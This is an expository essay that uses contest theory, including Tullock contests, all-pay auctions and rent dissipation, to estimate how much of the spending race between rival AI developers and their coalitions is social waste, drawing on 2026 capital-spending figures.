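# Wasteful Spending in Races Between Rival Coalitions of AI Developers

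## Contests, prizes and rival coalitions

Firms and governments that develop artificial intelligence compete largely by spending on computing power, data centres and researchers. Some of this spending improves the technology, but some only keeps a developer level with a rival who is also spending, and their relative positions would have been the same if both had spent less. Contest theory, a branch of economics that grew out of the study of lobbying, offers a way to calculate how large such spending becomes and how much of the winner's gain it uses up.

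Suppose two developers, A and B, are equally skilled. A orders a large shipment of chips to improve its chance of having the best model next year. B would have been content with the chips it had, but now orders as many as A. Once both shipments arrive, each developer has the same chance as before but has spent more money.

It is hard to tell from real firms' budgets whether they behave like this. According to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*, Meta and Google's owner Alphabet each added $10 billion to their spending plans on one day in April 2026. That took the year's total for the four largest spenders, who include Amazon and Microsoft, to as much as $725 billion. By the end of October, *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) put the large technology firms' AI spending for the year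 at $750 billion. Lee Sustar, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, attributed the bets to the seemingly high payoff of "AI leadership", which effectively describes a contest. But rising component prices accounted for part of Meta's increase, and Google's cloud business had more than $460 billion of contracted work still to deliver, so the simultaneous increases do not prove that either firm was responding to the other.

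The prize is whatever the winner gets and the others do not. For a firm it could be commercial leadership, which is how *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats it, with the laboratories that build the most capable models as the rivals. For a state it could be a military advantage or the power to set technical standards that everyone else has to follow. The same mathematics covers all of these cases. Corchón's survey of the field, *The theory of contests*, applies it to wars, patents, public contracts and the content of laws. It also notes that a rival's chance of winning can be read instead as its share of the prize. A firm that cares only about its average return values an even chance of a whole market as much as half the market for certain.

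### The parts of a contest

A contest is a game in which rivals spend resources they cannot recover to raise their chance of winning a prize. Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, call these outlays "irrevocable investments". Winners and losers both pay, whereas in an ordinary auction only the winner does. Data centres fit this description imperfectly, since a developer that loses the race can still rent out its chips. Spending is therefore not the same as social waste, which means resources used up without producing anything of equal value for anyone.

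How hard a rival competes depends on its stake, which is the difference between what a decision-maker gets by winning and by losing. A firm that would earn 100 as the winner and 40 as the runner-up has a stake of 60. If the loser gets nothing, the stake is the whole prize.

The remaining part is the contest success function, which converts everyone's spending into each rival's chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known one in 1980, in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (reprinted in 2008). In the basic form of a Tullock contest, a rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a developer that spends 30 against a rival's 10 wins three times in four. *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) explains why the higher bidder can lose in Tullock's original setting, where two players bid for a political favour.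 The politician may have other considerations, or may be unable to tell the bids apart precisely. In AI, the bigger spender can lose because research is uncertain, and the larger training run may still produce the weaker model.

Under this rule only proportions matter. Spending of 300 against 100 gives the same odds as 30 against 10, so rivals cancel each other's efforts when they raise spending in the same proportion. Corchón reports a proof by Stergios Skaperdas that narrows the choice of rule. Suppose that more spending always helps, that the rule treats all rivals alike, that only proportions count, and that the absence of one rival leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Then the rule must raise each rival's spending to the same fixed power and make its chance of winning equal to its share of the resulting total. The basic Tullock contest uses a power of one. A higher power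 makes the contest more decisive, so that a small lead in spending counts for more.

Corchón himself doubts the condition about absent rivals. His counterexample is a league of three teams in which two are equally likely to finish first, yet one of those two is certain to win if the third stays away. The odds also need not depend on proportions. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, they depend on the gap between the laboratories' arrival dates, and each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by the same factor. The Tullock rule is therefore a convenient starting point, but AI races need not follow it.

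### Two equal rivals

Let the prize be worth 100, and let A spend x while B spends y. A wins with a chance of x/(x + y), so its expected gain after costs is

100 · x/(x + y) − x.

One more unit of spending costs A exactly one unit. It also raises A's chance of winning by y/(x + y)², which is the derivative of x/(x + y) with respect to x, and with a prize of 100 that improvement is worth 100 · y/(x + y)². The improvement shrinks as x grows. A therefore does best to keep spending until the last unit brings in just what it costs:

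100 · y/(x + y)² = 1, which is the same as 100y = (x + y)².

B solves the same problem with x and y swapped and gets 100x = (x + y)². Since 100x and 100y both equal (x + y)², x and y are equal. Replacing y with x gives 100x = 4x², so x = 25.

Each developer spends 25 and wins half the time, for an expected gain of 25 (50 from the prize, less 25 in costs). Baye and colleagues get the same spending from the general formula for two players, in which each spends QR/4, where Q is the prize and R is the power in the success function. Here Q is 100 and R is 1, so each spends 25.

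This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rival can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep to theirs. Solving A's condition for x gives 10√y − y as A's best reply to any spending y by B. If B spends only 4, A does best to spend 16. B's best reply to 16 is 24, A's best reply to 24 is just under 25, and the escalation stops at 25. If B spent almost nothing, A could be almost sure of winning while also spending almost nothing, so nearly all of A's 25 is a response to B's spending.

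However, more spending by a rival raises the best reply only up to a point. Against a rival who spends 64, the best reply falls back to 16, because a good chance of winning has become too expensive.

### Cutting alone and cutting together

Suppose A halves its spending to 12.5 while B stays at 25. A saves 12.5, but its chance of winning falls from one half to one third. This lowers its expected prize money by 16.7, so it ends up worse off. If both halve their spending, the odds stay even and each keeps the 12.5 it saved. The table gives each developer's expected gain after costs, with A's first.

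| | B spends 25 | B spends 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends 25** | 25 and 25 | 41.7 and 20.8 |
| **A spends 12.5** | 20.8 and 41.7 | 37.5 and 37.5 |

A is better off in the top row whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B and the left-hand column. With only these two levels of spending to choose from, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma: each follows its own interest and both end up with 25, although each would get 37.5 if both halved their spending. A promise to halve spending does not solve the problem, because a developer that breaks the promise while the other keeps it gains 4.2, and the other loses 16.7. Something outside the contest, such as a treaty with inspections, would have to penalize the breach by more than 4.2.

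They could save even more than they would by halving their spending. If both spent nothing and tossed a coin, each could expect 50. Corchón concludes more generally that banning a contest between equals would leave every rival better off, since each spends only to keep the chance it would have had anyway.

### More rivals and dissipation

The calculation extends easily to any number of equal rivals. Call the number n and the prize V. If everyone spends x, a given rival faces (n − 1)x from the others and the total is nx, so its last unit of spending pays for itself when

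V · (n − 1)x/(nx)² = 1, which gives x = V(n − 1)/n².

Multiplying by n gives the total, V(n − 1)/n. Each rival wins V/n on average, and after paying its costs it keeps V/n². *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) states the same payoff as a special case of a more general result. For a prize of 100 the figures are these:

| Equal rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
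| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As rivals join, each one spends less because its chance of winning is smaller, but total spending rises. Economists use "dissipation" to mean the rivals' total spending as a share of the prize's value, and *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) uses the same ratio. Two equal rivals dissipate half the prize, and ten dissipate nine tenths. The ratio does not depend on the prize's value, so if investors decide that leadership in AI is worth twice what they had thought, the model predicts that spending will double and dissipation will stay the same.

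Early work was more pessimistic. Tullock first drew attention to these losses in 1967, in connection with rents, the economist's term for gains such as monopolies or subsidies that governments hand out and people compete for. Hillman and Ursprung (2016) recount in *Where are the Rent Seekers?* that he assumed at the time that the competition used up the whole value of the rent, and that other economists did the same when they estimated the losses. The assumption was convenient because figures on actual spending were hard to find, and economists could use the value of the rent instead.

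The 1980 model broke with this. Tullock explained that average cost and marginal cost are not necessarily the same. In the example with two developers, the last unit A spends brings in exactly one unit of expected prize, so A has no reason to spend another. But A's 25 units bring in 50 in total, because the earlier units earned more than they cost. This surplus is the part of the prize that the contest does not use up, and it shrinks as the number of rivals grows. Corchón's remark that spending in Tullock's case amounts to the value of the prize is therefore approximately right for large numbers of rivals, but inaccurate for two or three.

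### From a single rival to a coalition

So far each side has been a single decision-maker. A coalition is a set of firms or states that decide separately but win or lose the race together. In Corchón's version of the model, each member chooses its own spending and bears its own cost, while the coalition's chance of winning depends on its members' total spending. A dollar spent by one member improves every member's prospects, but the member spending it weighs only its own gain against the cost. This creates a temptation to free ride, which means to spend less because one benefits from other members' spending.

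A coalition's spending thus depends on factors that don't apply to a single firm. One is whether all members enjoy the prize in full or have to divide it. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025) adds the number of members, how their separate investments combine, and what each member knows. Corchón acknowledges that some coalitions keep their members in line through punishment or ostracism. If that discipline were perfect, the coalition would choose its spending as a single actor, and the calculation for A and B would apply to it, with the members' combined gain as the prize.

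Two kinds of coalition matter for AI. The first is a developer together with the investors and suppliers who profit from its success. For instance, Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* reports that in October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to put $3 billion into a stock offering by Meta, which plans to expand its use of Nvidia's chips. The second is a state together with its AI firms, both of which stand to gain if their country leads. Coalitions can overlap, as when Amazon invested in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, according to Business Standard.

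The finding that two sides use up half the prize rests on four assumptions, none of which fits actual coalitions of AI developers well. First, each side acts as a single actor, with no free riding among its members. Second, both sides have the same stake, the same costs and the same effect for each dollar spent. Without this equality, a ban on the contest might not benefit everyone. Corchón calculates that a rival who values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as its opponent does better in the contest than it would with a fair coin toss. Third, nobody joins, leaves or changes coalition in response to the contest. Fourth, the loser gets nothing, so it neither uses the winner's technology nor shares in any danger that comes with it.

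## Which spending on compute and talent is waste

When two equal developers compete for a prize worth 100, they spend 50 between them. Whether society also loses 50 depends on what they spend it on. If developer A pays a researcher an extra million dollars to stay, that only transfers the money from A to the researcher. If A builds a data centre that then stands idle, society loses the builders' time, the steel and the chips, which could have been used elsewhere.

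The social waste in a race is the opportunity cost of the resources rivals use because of the race, minus the value of what the race produces for anyone, including customers and competitors. Opportunity cost is what the resources would have been worth in their best alternative use. A developer's accounts are a poor guide to this waste because they include payments that only transferred money and leave out benefits to other people.

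### Monopoly, theft and import licences

The idea that competition for a prize can waste resources came out of the study of monopolies. When a monopolist raises its price, some customers stop buying even though they would have paid what the product costs to make. Economists had long counted these missed sales as a loss, but not the extra money paid by customers who kept buying, because the monopolist gained what those customers lost. By this measure, the cost of monopolies and tariffs looked very small, as Tullock noted in 1967 in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (reprinted in 2008).

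Tullock objected that firms use up resources trying to become the monopolist, and that the monopolist uses up more trying to remain one. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, explain the point with his example of theft. A theft moves money from the victim to the thief and leaves the total unchanged. Before it happens, however, many would-be thieves have used time and equipment to plan it, and only one of them will get the money. The loss includes the efforts of the thieves who fail, and it has already occurred when the money changes hands. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, states the general principle that "transfers are converted into social costs" when people use real resources to capture them.

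Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), described how this happens with import licences. Some governments allocated licences for imported materials in proportion to each firm's production capacity. A firm could get more licences by building a larger factory, even if part of its existing one stood idle for lack of materials. When the total number of licences was fixed, the extra capacity did not increase total imports. Computing power would play the same role as these factories if developers bought it mainly to impress investors or attract researchers, and not to run it.

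Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds came to 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and that import licences alone were worth about 15% of Turkey's gross national product in 1968. These are estimates of the rents, not the resources people used up pursuing them. Krueger had no direct measure of those resources, but argued that rents this large would surely attract competitors.

Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, assumed that competition to obtain a monopoly turns its entire expected profit into cost. If ten firms have an equal chance of winning a monopoly worth $1 million, each will spend $100,000 trying to win it, for a total of $1 million. The winner still makes a large profit, so anyone who looks only at the winner will miss most of the cost. This result requires free entry into the competition.

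Posner also recognized that such spending may be of some use. American regulators once kept air fares above cost, and the airlines competed through better service until the extra profit was gone. Passengers enjoyed the service, but it was worth less to them than it cost to provide, since otherwise the airlines would have offered it without the high fares. An AI developer that gives away an expensive product to win users could likewise be giving them something useful that is worth less to them than it costs.

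### Why the loss is hard to measure

Calculating the loss from an actual contest requires knowing what resources the rivals used to pursue the prize. Hillman and Long point out that outsiders usually cannot observe these resources, and that winners of political favours tend to credit their success to effort and competence. Researchers have therefore tried indirect measures. Hillman and Ursprung mention the share of lawyers in a population and the number of expensive restaurants and golf courses in capital cities, where lobbyists can meet officials. They consider this evidence useful but impressionistic.

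The alternative is to use contest theory to work out how much rivals would spend, given the value of the prize. According to Hillman and Long, that value is a fair estimate of the loss when there are very many rivals, or when the highest spender always wins and the rivals value the prize equally. In most other cases it is too high. Tullock came to believe that people spent much less on seeking political favours than those favours were worth.

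The largest AI firms publish their capital spending every quarter, but nobody knows what winning the race is worth or how much these firms would have spent without rivals. The published totals also combine purchases that have very different consequences for society, so this section considers them separately.

### Scarce chips and scarce researchers

Posner's main calculation assumes that rivals can buy what they need at a constant unit cost. In a note, he considers a unit cost that rises with the quantity bought. Suppliers then earn more than their costs, and this excess is a gain to them rather than a loss to society.

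Suppose that a factory can make 100 chips, the first at a cost of $10,000 and each further one at slightly more, up to $30,000 for the last. If all of them sell for $30,000, the buyers pay $3 million, while production costs about $2 million. The remaining $1 million is a transfer from the buyers to the factory. If rival developers then bid the price up to $50,000 and the factory cannot make any more chips, they pay another $2 million for the same 100 chips. The only new loss to society is that some buyers with less money, such as university laboratories, may have to go without chips and not do their research.

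Such a transfer can still lead to waste. Krueger and Posner both made this argument about bribes. A bribe only moves money to an official, but the prospect of bribes makes people compete for official posts, and some spend years on education to qualify. High profits on chips similarly attract other firms into chip design. Their spending is wasteful if it only moves sales from one chip maker to another, and useful if it leads to more or better chips.

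Pay for leading researchers is much like the price of scarce chips, because the number of experienced people can hardly grow within a year or two. Suppose a researcher's work at a medical institute is worth $2 million a year to society. An AI developer pays her $10 million a year to move because she improves its chance of beating a rival, but her new work is worth only $1.5 million a year to society. Society loses $0.5 million a year, one twentieth of her new pay. If her new work were worth $3 million, society would gain from the move. If she had already worked for the developer and the $10 million only persuaded her to stay, her pay would involve no direct loss.

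Two rivals who bid against each other for one researcher therefore probably waste less than two who spend the same money on unnecessary data centres. Posner made a similar argument for auctioning television licences. Applicants would pay the government the money they would otherwise spend on lawyers and hearings, and the government could use it for something else.

### Duplicated research

Developers that work on similar models in secret pay more than once for much the same research. Economists have studied this problem through patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery gets the whole reward. In the model in Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for research that leads to the discovery at an uncertain date, and spending more makes an early date more likely. With the number of firms fixed, each spends more than would be best for all of them together,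 because it ignores how its spending reduces the others' chances of winning. If research is efficient only above a certain scale, too many firms also enter the race. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that an industry can spend too much on research in total even while each firm does too little, because the firms repeat one another's work.

The usual defense of duplicate spending is that a second attempt may succeed where the first fails. How far this justifies the cost depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. Suppose a discovery is worth 100, two developers succeed or fail independently, and each has an even chance of the reward if both succeed. The second attempt adds value for society only if the first fails, but the second developer also has a chance of the reward when the first succeeds.

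| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Value added by the second attempt | Expected reward for the second developer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

The difference between the last two columns is the expected reward that the first developer loses when the second makes an attempt. In the middle row, an attempt that costs 30 is profitable for the second developer, who expects 37.5, but it adds only 25, so society loses 5. If the attempt cost 20, society would gain 5. In the bottom row, the second developer would be willing to spend up to 49.5 on an attempt that adds only 9.

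Duplication is thus most wasteful when success is nearly certain. Training a model by a known method on more chips is probably closer to the bottom row, and exploratory research is closer to the top one. A second attempt also adds less if the two developers use the same ideas, because they are then likely to fail together. If they always succeed or fail together, it adds nothing.

Parallel attempts can also make a discovery happen sooner. If two developers would each need two years on average, and the breakthrough is equally likely at any moment, the first will succeed after one year on average. Whether this is worth the cost of a second laboratory depends on how much people gain from having the technology a year earlier, and on whether that year could have been used to make it safer.

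Patent-race models also leave out the benefit of competition between sellers. In AI, the second developer to finish a model can usually still sell it, and customers who can choose between two similar models tend to pay less than they would pay a monopolist. Part of the training that looks duplicated is therefore needed to keep prices competitive. The argument that races lead to too much research is also weaker where the loser can learn from the winner, because developers gain less from finishing first.

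### Chips, power and buildings after the race

Much of what developers buy has other uses. They can use the same chips to train a model this year and serve customers next year, and buildings and power lines last longer than chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google's breakdown of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026. About 65% went into servers and networking equipment, which Google generally expects to use for six years. The rest went into data centres, which have useful lives of seven to forty years.

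If customers will eventually need all this capacity, the race may only have caused firms to build it too early. Suppose a firm builds a data centre in 2026 that it would otherwise have built in 2028. The wasted part of the cost is two years' interest on the money, plus the disadvantage of owning 2026 chips in 2028, when the same sum would have bought better ones. The loss from obsolescence is small for a power line and potentially large for a processor.

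Spending on electricity has to be split in a similar way. A power station that a developer pays for can supply households after the data centre closes. When a developer instead buys power from existing stations, other users may pay more for theirs. Part of the increase is a transfer to the power companies, and the rest of the harm is what those users can no longer afford to do.

When hardware is retired early, the accounting loss is not a good measure of waste. A server that cost $60,000 and was meant to last six years still has a book value of $30,000 after three. If its owner buys a faster server and sells the old one to a firm that needs it, society loses little. If the owner scraps it, society loses the value of three more years of service, minus the cost of the electricity, maintenance and floor space the server would have needed. This loss can be far less than $30,000 if newer chips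 do the same work with much less power, and scrapping the server may be the right decision. Any waste would then have come from buying too many servers originally.

### Spending that enlarges the prize

Rivals spend more when they expect to get something back, so a race whose spending produces something useful does not necessarily waste less. Chung (1996) examined this effect in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts* by letting the prize grow with the rivals' total spending. One of his examples is research in which knowledge from all the competitors makes the eventual monopoly more profitable.

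His formula gives a striking result for the two equal developers. Let the prize be 100 plus 0.5 for every unit that either of them spends. With x and y again standing for the spending of A and B, A's expected gain after costs is

x/(x + y) · [100 + 0.5(x + y)] − x = 100 · x/(x + y) − 0.5x.

This is the same as the original contest for a prize of 100, except that each unit of spending effectively costs A only 0.5. A keeps spending until the last unit brings in 0.5, so 100y/(x + y)² = 0.5. B faces the same condition, so x and y are both 50.

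The developers therefore spend 100 instead of 50. The prize grows to 150, which leaves 50 after costs. Without any spending, the prize would have been 100 with no costs, so the net loss is 50, the same as in the original contest. If each unit of spending enlarged the prize by 0.9, total spending would rise to 500, and the net loss would still be 50. Total spending therefore doesn't measure waste. Neither does dissipation, the share of the prize that is spent, which rises from half in the original contest to ten elevenths in the last case while the loss stays the same.

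The same calculation applies to chips that a developer can resell for half their price. Each unit spent costs the developer a net 0.5, so the rivals spend twice as much and the net loss stays at 50. If the benefit instead goes to someone outside the race, the rivals have no reason to spend more, so the benefit reduces the loss. The table compares these cases for two equal rivals and a prize of 100.

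| What happens to half of each unit spent | Total spending | Net loss to society |
|---|---|---|
| It produces nothing, like the other half | 50 | 50 |
| It adds to the winner's prize | 100 | 50 |
| The developer recovers it by resale | 100 | 50 |
| It benefits customers or suppliers | 50 | 25 |

The last row assumes that no one competes wastefully for suppliers' gains. For AI, this suggests that the resale value of data centres is weaker evidence against waste than it first appears. Low prices for customers and high profits for chip makers are stronger evidence, even though developers would rather avoid both.

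Additional spending rarely enlarges the prize at a constant rate. In Chung's example, the prize is twice the square root of total spending, so returns diminish. The surplus after costs is largest when total spending is 1, which produces a prize of 2 and a surplus of 1. Two rivals under the basic Tullock rule together spend 2.25, which produces a prize of 3 and a surplus of 0.75, so they lose a quarter of the largest possible surplus. With ten rivals, total spending rises to 3.61 and the loss to 81%.

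Chung explains that rivals overspend because, at the total spending that maximizes their combined surplus, spending a little more hardly changes that surplus but raises the spender's chance of winning it. He proposed measuring the damage as the share of the maximum surplus that the contest destroys, because the usual ratio of spending to prize would count useful spending as a loss.

Spending can also be too low. In Chung's example, this happens when the power in the success function is below one half. Outspending a rival then does little to improve a developer's chance of winning, and each developer would like others to pay for enlarging the prize. With a power of one quarter, two rivals spend only about 0.56, although 1 would be best.

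Chung counts only the rivals' own gains. He notes that innovators typically cannot capture the full benefit of their innovations, which tends to make research spending too low. If AI is worth much more to its users than they pay for it, spending that looks excessive to developers could still be too low for society. If AI causes harm that developers do not pay for, spending that looks reasonable to them could be too high for society.

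### Capital spending in 2026

The four largest spenders, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald. This was 84% more than a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays a Financial Times report, gives a figure of $207 billion. Fitzgerald's figure is higher at least partly because it includes Amazon's finance leases.

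In January the four firms' forecasts for the year added up to at least $640 billion. The range was $720–745 billion by July and $720–740 billion at the end of October, and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) also reports the October figure. Planned spending grew a great deal in the first half of the year but has changed little since the firms' first-quarter reports, which put the total at up to $725 billion. In October Meta raised the lower end of its forecast by $5 billion. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, which is a sign of scarcity rather than restraint.

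These totals show how much money the firms have committed, but they include some spending unrelated to the race and omit some spending on it. About $28 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter went to businesses other than AWS, its cloud division. Capital spending excludes researchers' salaries and can miss data centres that a firm rents. Meta, for example, owns only 20% of two projects expected to cost $41 billion and will lease the facilities from 2028 and 2029. The totals also record chips at the price the buyer paid, so they include the chip makers' profits.

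### Who uses the computing power

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving customers. Only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

The estimate covers a single company, and the proportions may have changed considerably as the number of users has grown. It still suggests that most of the duplication is in experiments rather than published training runs, because experiments use more computing power and competitors rarely publish the ones that fail. A laboratory can therefore spend a lot of money on an idea that a rival has already found not to work. Nobody outside the laboratories can compare their experiments, so the breakdown only indicates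 how much spending could be duplicated, and outsiders don't know the actual amount.

Revenue is easier to observe. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue rose by 103% to $30.7 billion and Microsoft Azure's rose by 48% to $33.2 billion, as ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports. AWS revenue rose by 39% to $46 billion, according to Finance.ua. The total of about $110 billion includes ordinary storage and web hosting, so not all of it is AI revenue, although such rapid growth on this scale would be hard to explain without AI.

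Customers who pay for computing power presumably expect it to be worth at least its price to them. Their demand is good evidence that the capacity is being used, but weaker evidence that society benefits, because some of these customers are AI developers. If a developer rents a cloud provider's chips only to keep up with a rival, the provider can report strong demand even though the spending is wasteful from society's point of view.

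### Pay offers

The best-known pay offers date from 2025. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed on a podcast that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million to members of his staff. The New York Times reported the following month that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

Altman's claim needs some caution because he was describing a competitor's conduct, and money offered is not necessarily paid. Even so, such sums show how much a developer may be willing to pay for a small improvement in its prospects. They are very weak evidence of waste, which depends on what the researchers would have done otherwise. They are also small next to the spending on equipment. Paying a thousand people $250 million each over four years would cost $62.5 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the four firms plan to invest in 2026.

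### Overinvestment or justified demand

People who think the firms are investing too much can point to their cash flow. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports that the four firms invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations brought in $498 billion in cash. A year earlier, operations had brought in $144 billion more than the firms invested. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in. Finance.ua reports that the firms' combined market value fell by almost $900 billion after they published their results, and that Google's managers admitted AI answers do not yet earn as much advertising revenue as ordinary search links.

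The gap between spending and income may widen. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that large cloud companies could invest as much as $1,163 billion in 2027 and spend about $163 billion more than they take in. Meta has said that its Muse model is expensive to run and that it expects to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta's profits from the model depend on this improvement and on revenue it does not yet have.

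The opposing view is that the firms are responding to customer demand. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, links strong cloud growth at both Alphabet and Microsoft to demand for AI, and Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, describes strong demand alongside enormous spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes that AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. On this view, negative cash flow is expected because firms pay for a data centre upfront and earn the money back over many years. But Jassy has an interest in defending his company's plans, and such forecasts did not reassure Amazon's shareholders.

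Both sides are mainly arguing about whether the investments will be profitable, which is separate from whether they are wasteful. A firm can lose its shareholders' money and still benefit society, if customers get cheap computing power that is worth more to them than it cost to provide. Spending can also be profitable but wasteful, as it is for both developers in the basic contest.

The cloud figures make it unlikely that most of the new capacity is useless, but rivalry may still have led firms to build too much of it or build it too soon. Testing this would require seeing what the same firms buy when their rivals also hold back. Fitzgerald expects the four to invest about a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry slows down. A joint slowdown would give some evidence of how much of that investment is needed to serve customers, provided it restricted only the training of new models and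 left firms free to build for customers.

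## How much of the prize two rivals spend

Two equal rivals in the basic Tullock contest together spend half the value of the prize. Under other assumptions, they may spend almost none of it or all of it. The share depends largely on how strongly spending affects the outcome, how much each side gains by winning, and whether one side can see the other's spending before choosing its own. To separate these effects from free riding, we assume that each side is a unitary coalition, which chooses its spending as one actor to maximize its members' combined gain.

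### How much a lead in spending counts

Under the general Tullock rule, if A spends x and B spends y, A wins with probability xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ). The exponent r measures the contest's decisiveness, meaning how much outspending a rival improves the odds of winning. If A spends twice as much as B, its odds are 2ʳ to 1.

One more unit of spending by A raises its chance of winning by r · xʳ⁻¹yʳ/(xʳ + yʳ)². When both rivals spend the same amount, this simplifies to r/(4x). With a prize of 100, A stops adding spending when one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit, so 100r/(4x) = 1 and each rival spends 25r. Together they spend 50r, which is a fraction r/2 of the prize.

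| Power r | A's chance if it spends twice as much as B | Total spending by equal rivals | Each expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 5 | 47.5 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 67% | 50 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 74% | 75 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 100 | 0 |

The formula does not hold when r is above 2. For r = 3, each rival would spend 75 for an even chance of winning 100, losing 25 on average, so each would do better to spend nothing. Tullock published numerical examples in 1980 in which total spending likewise exceeded the value of the prize. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) points out that he knew these could not be equilibria. It is not an equilibrium for both rivals to spend nothing either, because one of them could then win the prize by spending a tiny amount.

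### When the highest spender always wins

As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender wins for certain, however small the lead, and the losers still pay. Economists have used this auction to model research races, lobbying and political campaigns (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996, *The all-pay auction with complete information*).

No pair of fixed budgets is stable in such an auction. If A planned to spend 40, B would spend 41, A would then prefer 42, and so on up to 100, where winning stops being worthwhile. If B spends 100, A does best to spend nothing, but then B could have won with 1.

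The solution is a mixed strategy, in which each rival chooses its spending at random. For two equal rivals and a prize of 100, every amount between 0 and 100 is equally likely. If B chooses this way and A spends 30, A wins 30% of the time, so it wins back 30 on average, exactly what it spent. The same is true of any other amount up to 100, so A has no reason to prefer one amount and may as well choose at random too. Each rival spends 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the whole value of the prize.

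The equilibrium only requires that a rival cannot predict a firm's budget well enough to outspend it by a little. Firms do not choose their budgets at random, but keeping their plans secret can make the budgets unpredictable enough.

Actual spending can exceed the prize even though average spending cannot. If the prize is 100 and A wins it by spending 80 against B's 70, A gains 20, B loses 70, and their total spending is 150. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, calculate that two rivals in an all-pay auction spend more than the prize half the time. With very many rivals, this happens 44% of the time. In equilibrium, no rival can lose money on average, because one that expected a loss could spend nothing instead. The rivals' combined expected gain is the prize minus their average total spending, so their average total spending cannot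 exceed the prize.

The same limit applies to Tullock contests with a power above 2. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game*, show that these contests have a mixed-strategy equilibrium, and that average spending equals the prize when rivals can choose any amount. Above a power of 2, making the contest more decisive therefore cannot raise average spending between equal rivals.

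In an all-pay auction, equal rivals together spend an amount equal to the prize on average, however many there are, so each of n rivals spends an average of 1/n of it. Spending becomes more uneven as the number of rivals grows. Under Hillman and Samet's formula, ten rivals competing for a prize of 100 each spend an average of 10, but half the time a given rival spends less than 0.2, and much of the total comes from the few who happen to spend a lot.

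Hillman and Samet also found two conditions that lower the total. The first is a minimum outlay, such as the price of the smallest training run that could produce a competitive model. If two rivals must each spend either nothing or at least 40, each stays out 40% of the time. Both stay out 16% of the time, so nobody wins the prize, and average total spending falls to 84. The second is a dislike of risk, which reduces spending because each outlay is a gamble.

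### Unequal stakes

Now let A's stake be v₁ and B's stake v₂. In the basic Tullock contest, A spends until v₁y/(x + y)² = 1, and B until v₂x/(x + y)² = 1. It follows that v₁y = v₂x, so the rivals spend in proportion to their stakes. B's share of total spending is therefore v₂/(v₁ + v₂). Call the total S and replace y in A's condition with S · v₂/(v₁ + v₂):

v₁ · S · v₂/(v₁ + v₂) = S², which gives S = v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂).

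If A's stake is 100 and B's is 50, A spends 22.2 and B spends 11.1, for a total of 33.3. When B's stake falls, B spends less, so A can spend less too.

In the all-pay auction, B never spends more than 50, because winning is worth no more than that to B. A could therefore secure the prize by spending just over 50, for a gain of almost 50. In equilibrium, A expects to gain 50 and B expects to gain nothing. Baye and colleagues show that this happens when A chooses its spending at random between 0 and 50, with every amount equally likely, and B spends nothing half the time and otherwise chooses in the same way as A.

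A thus spends 25 on average and B 12.5, for a total of 37.5. In general, A's average is v₂/2. B takes part with a chance of v₂/v₁ and then also spends v₂/2 on average, so the total is

(v₂/2)(1 + v₂/v₁).

| Stakes of A and B | Total in the basic Tullock contest | Average total in the all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 and 90 | 47.4 | 85.5 |
| 100 and 50 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
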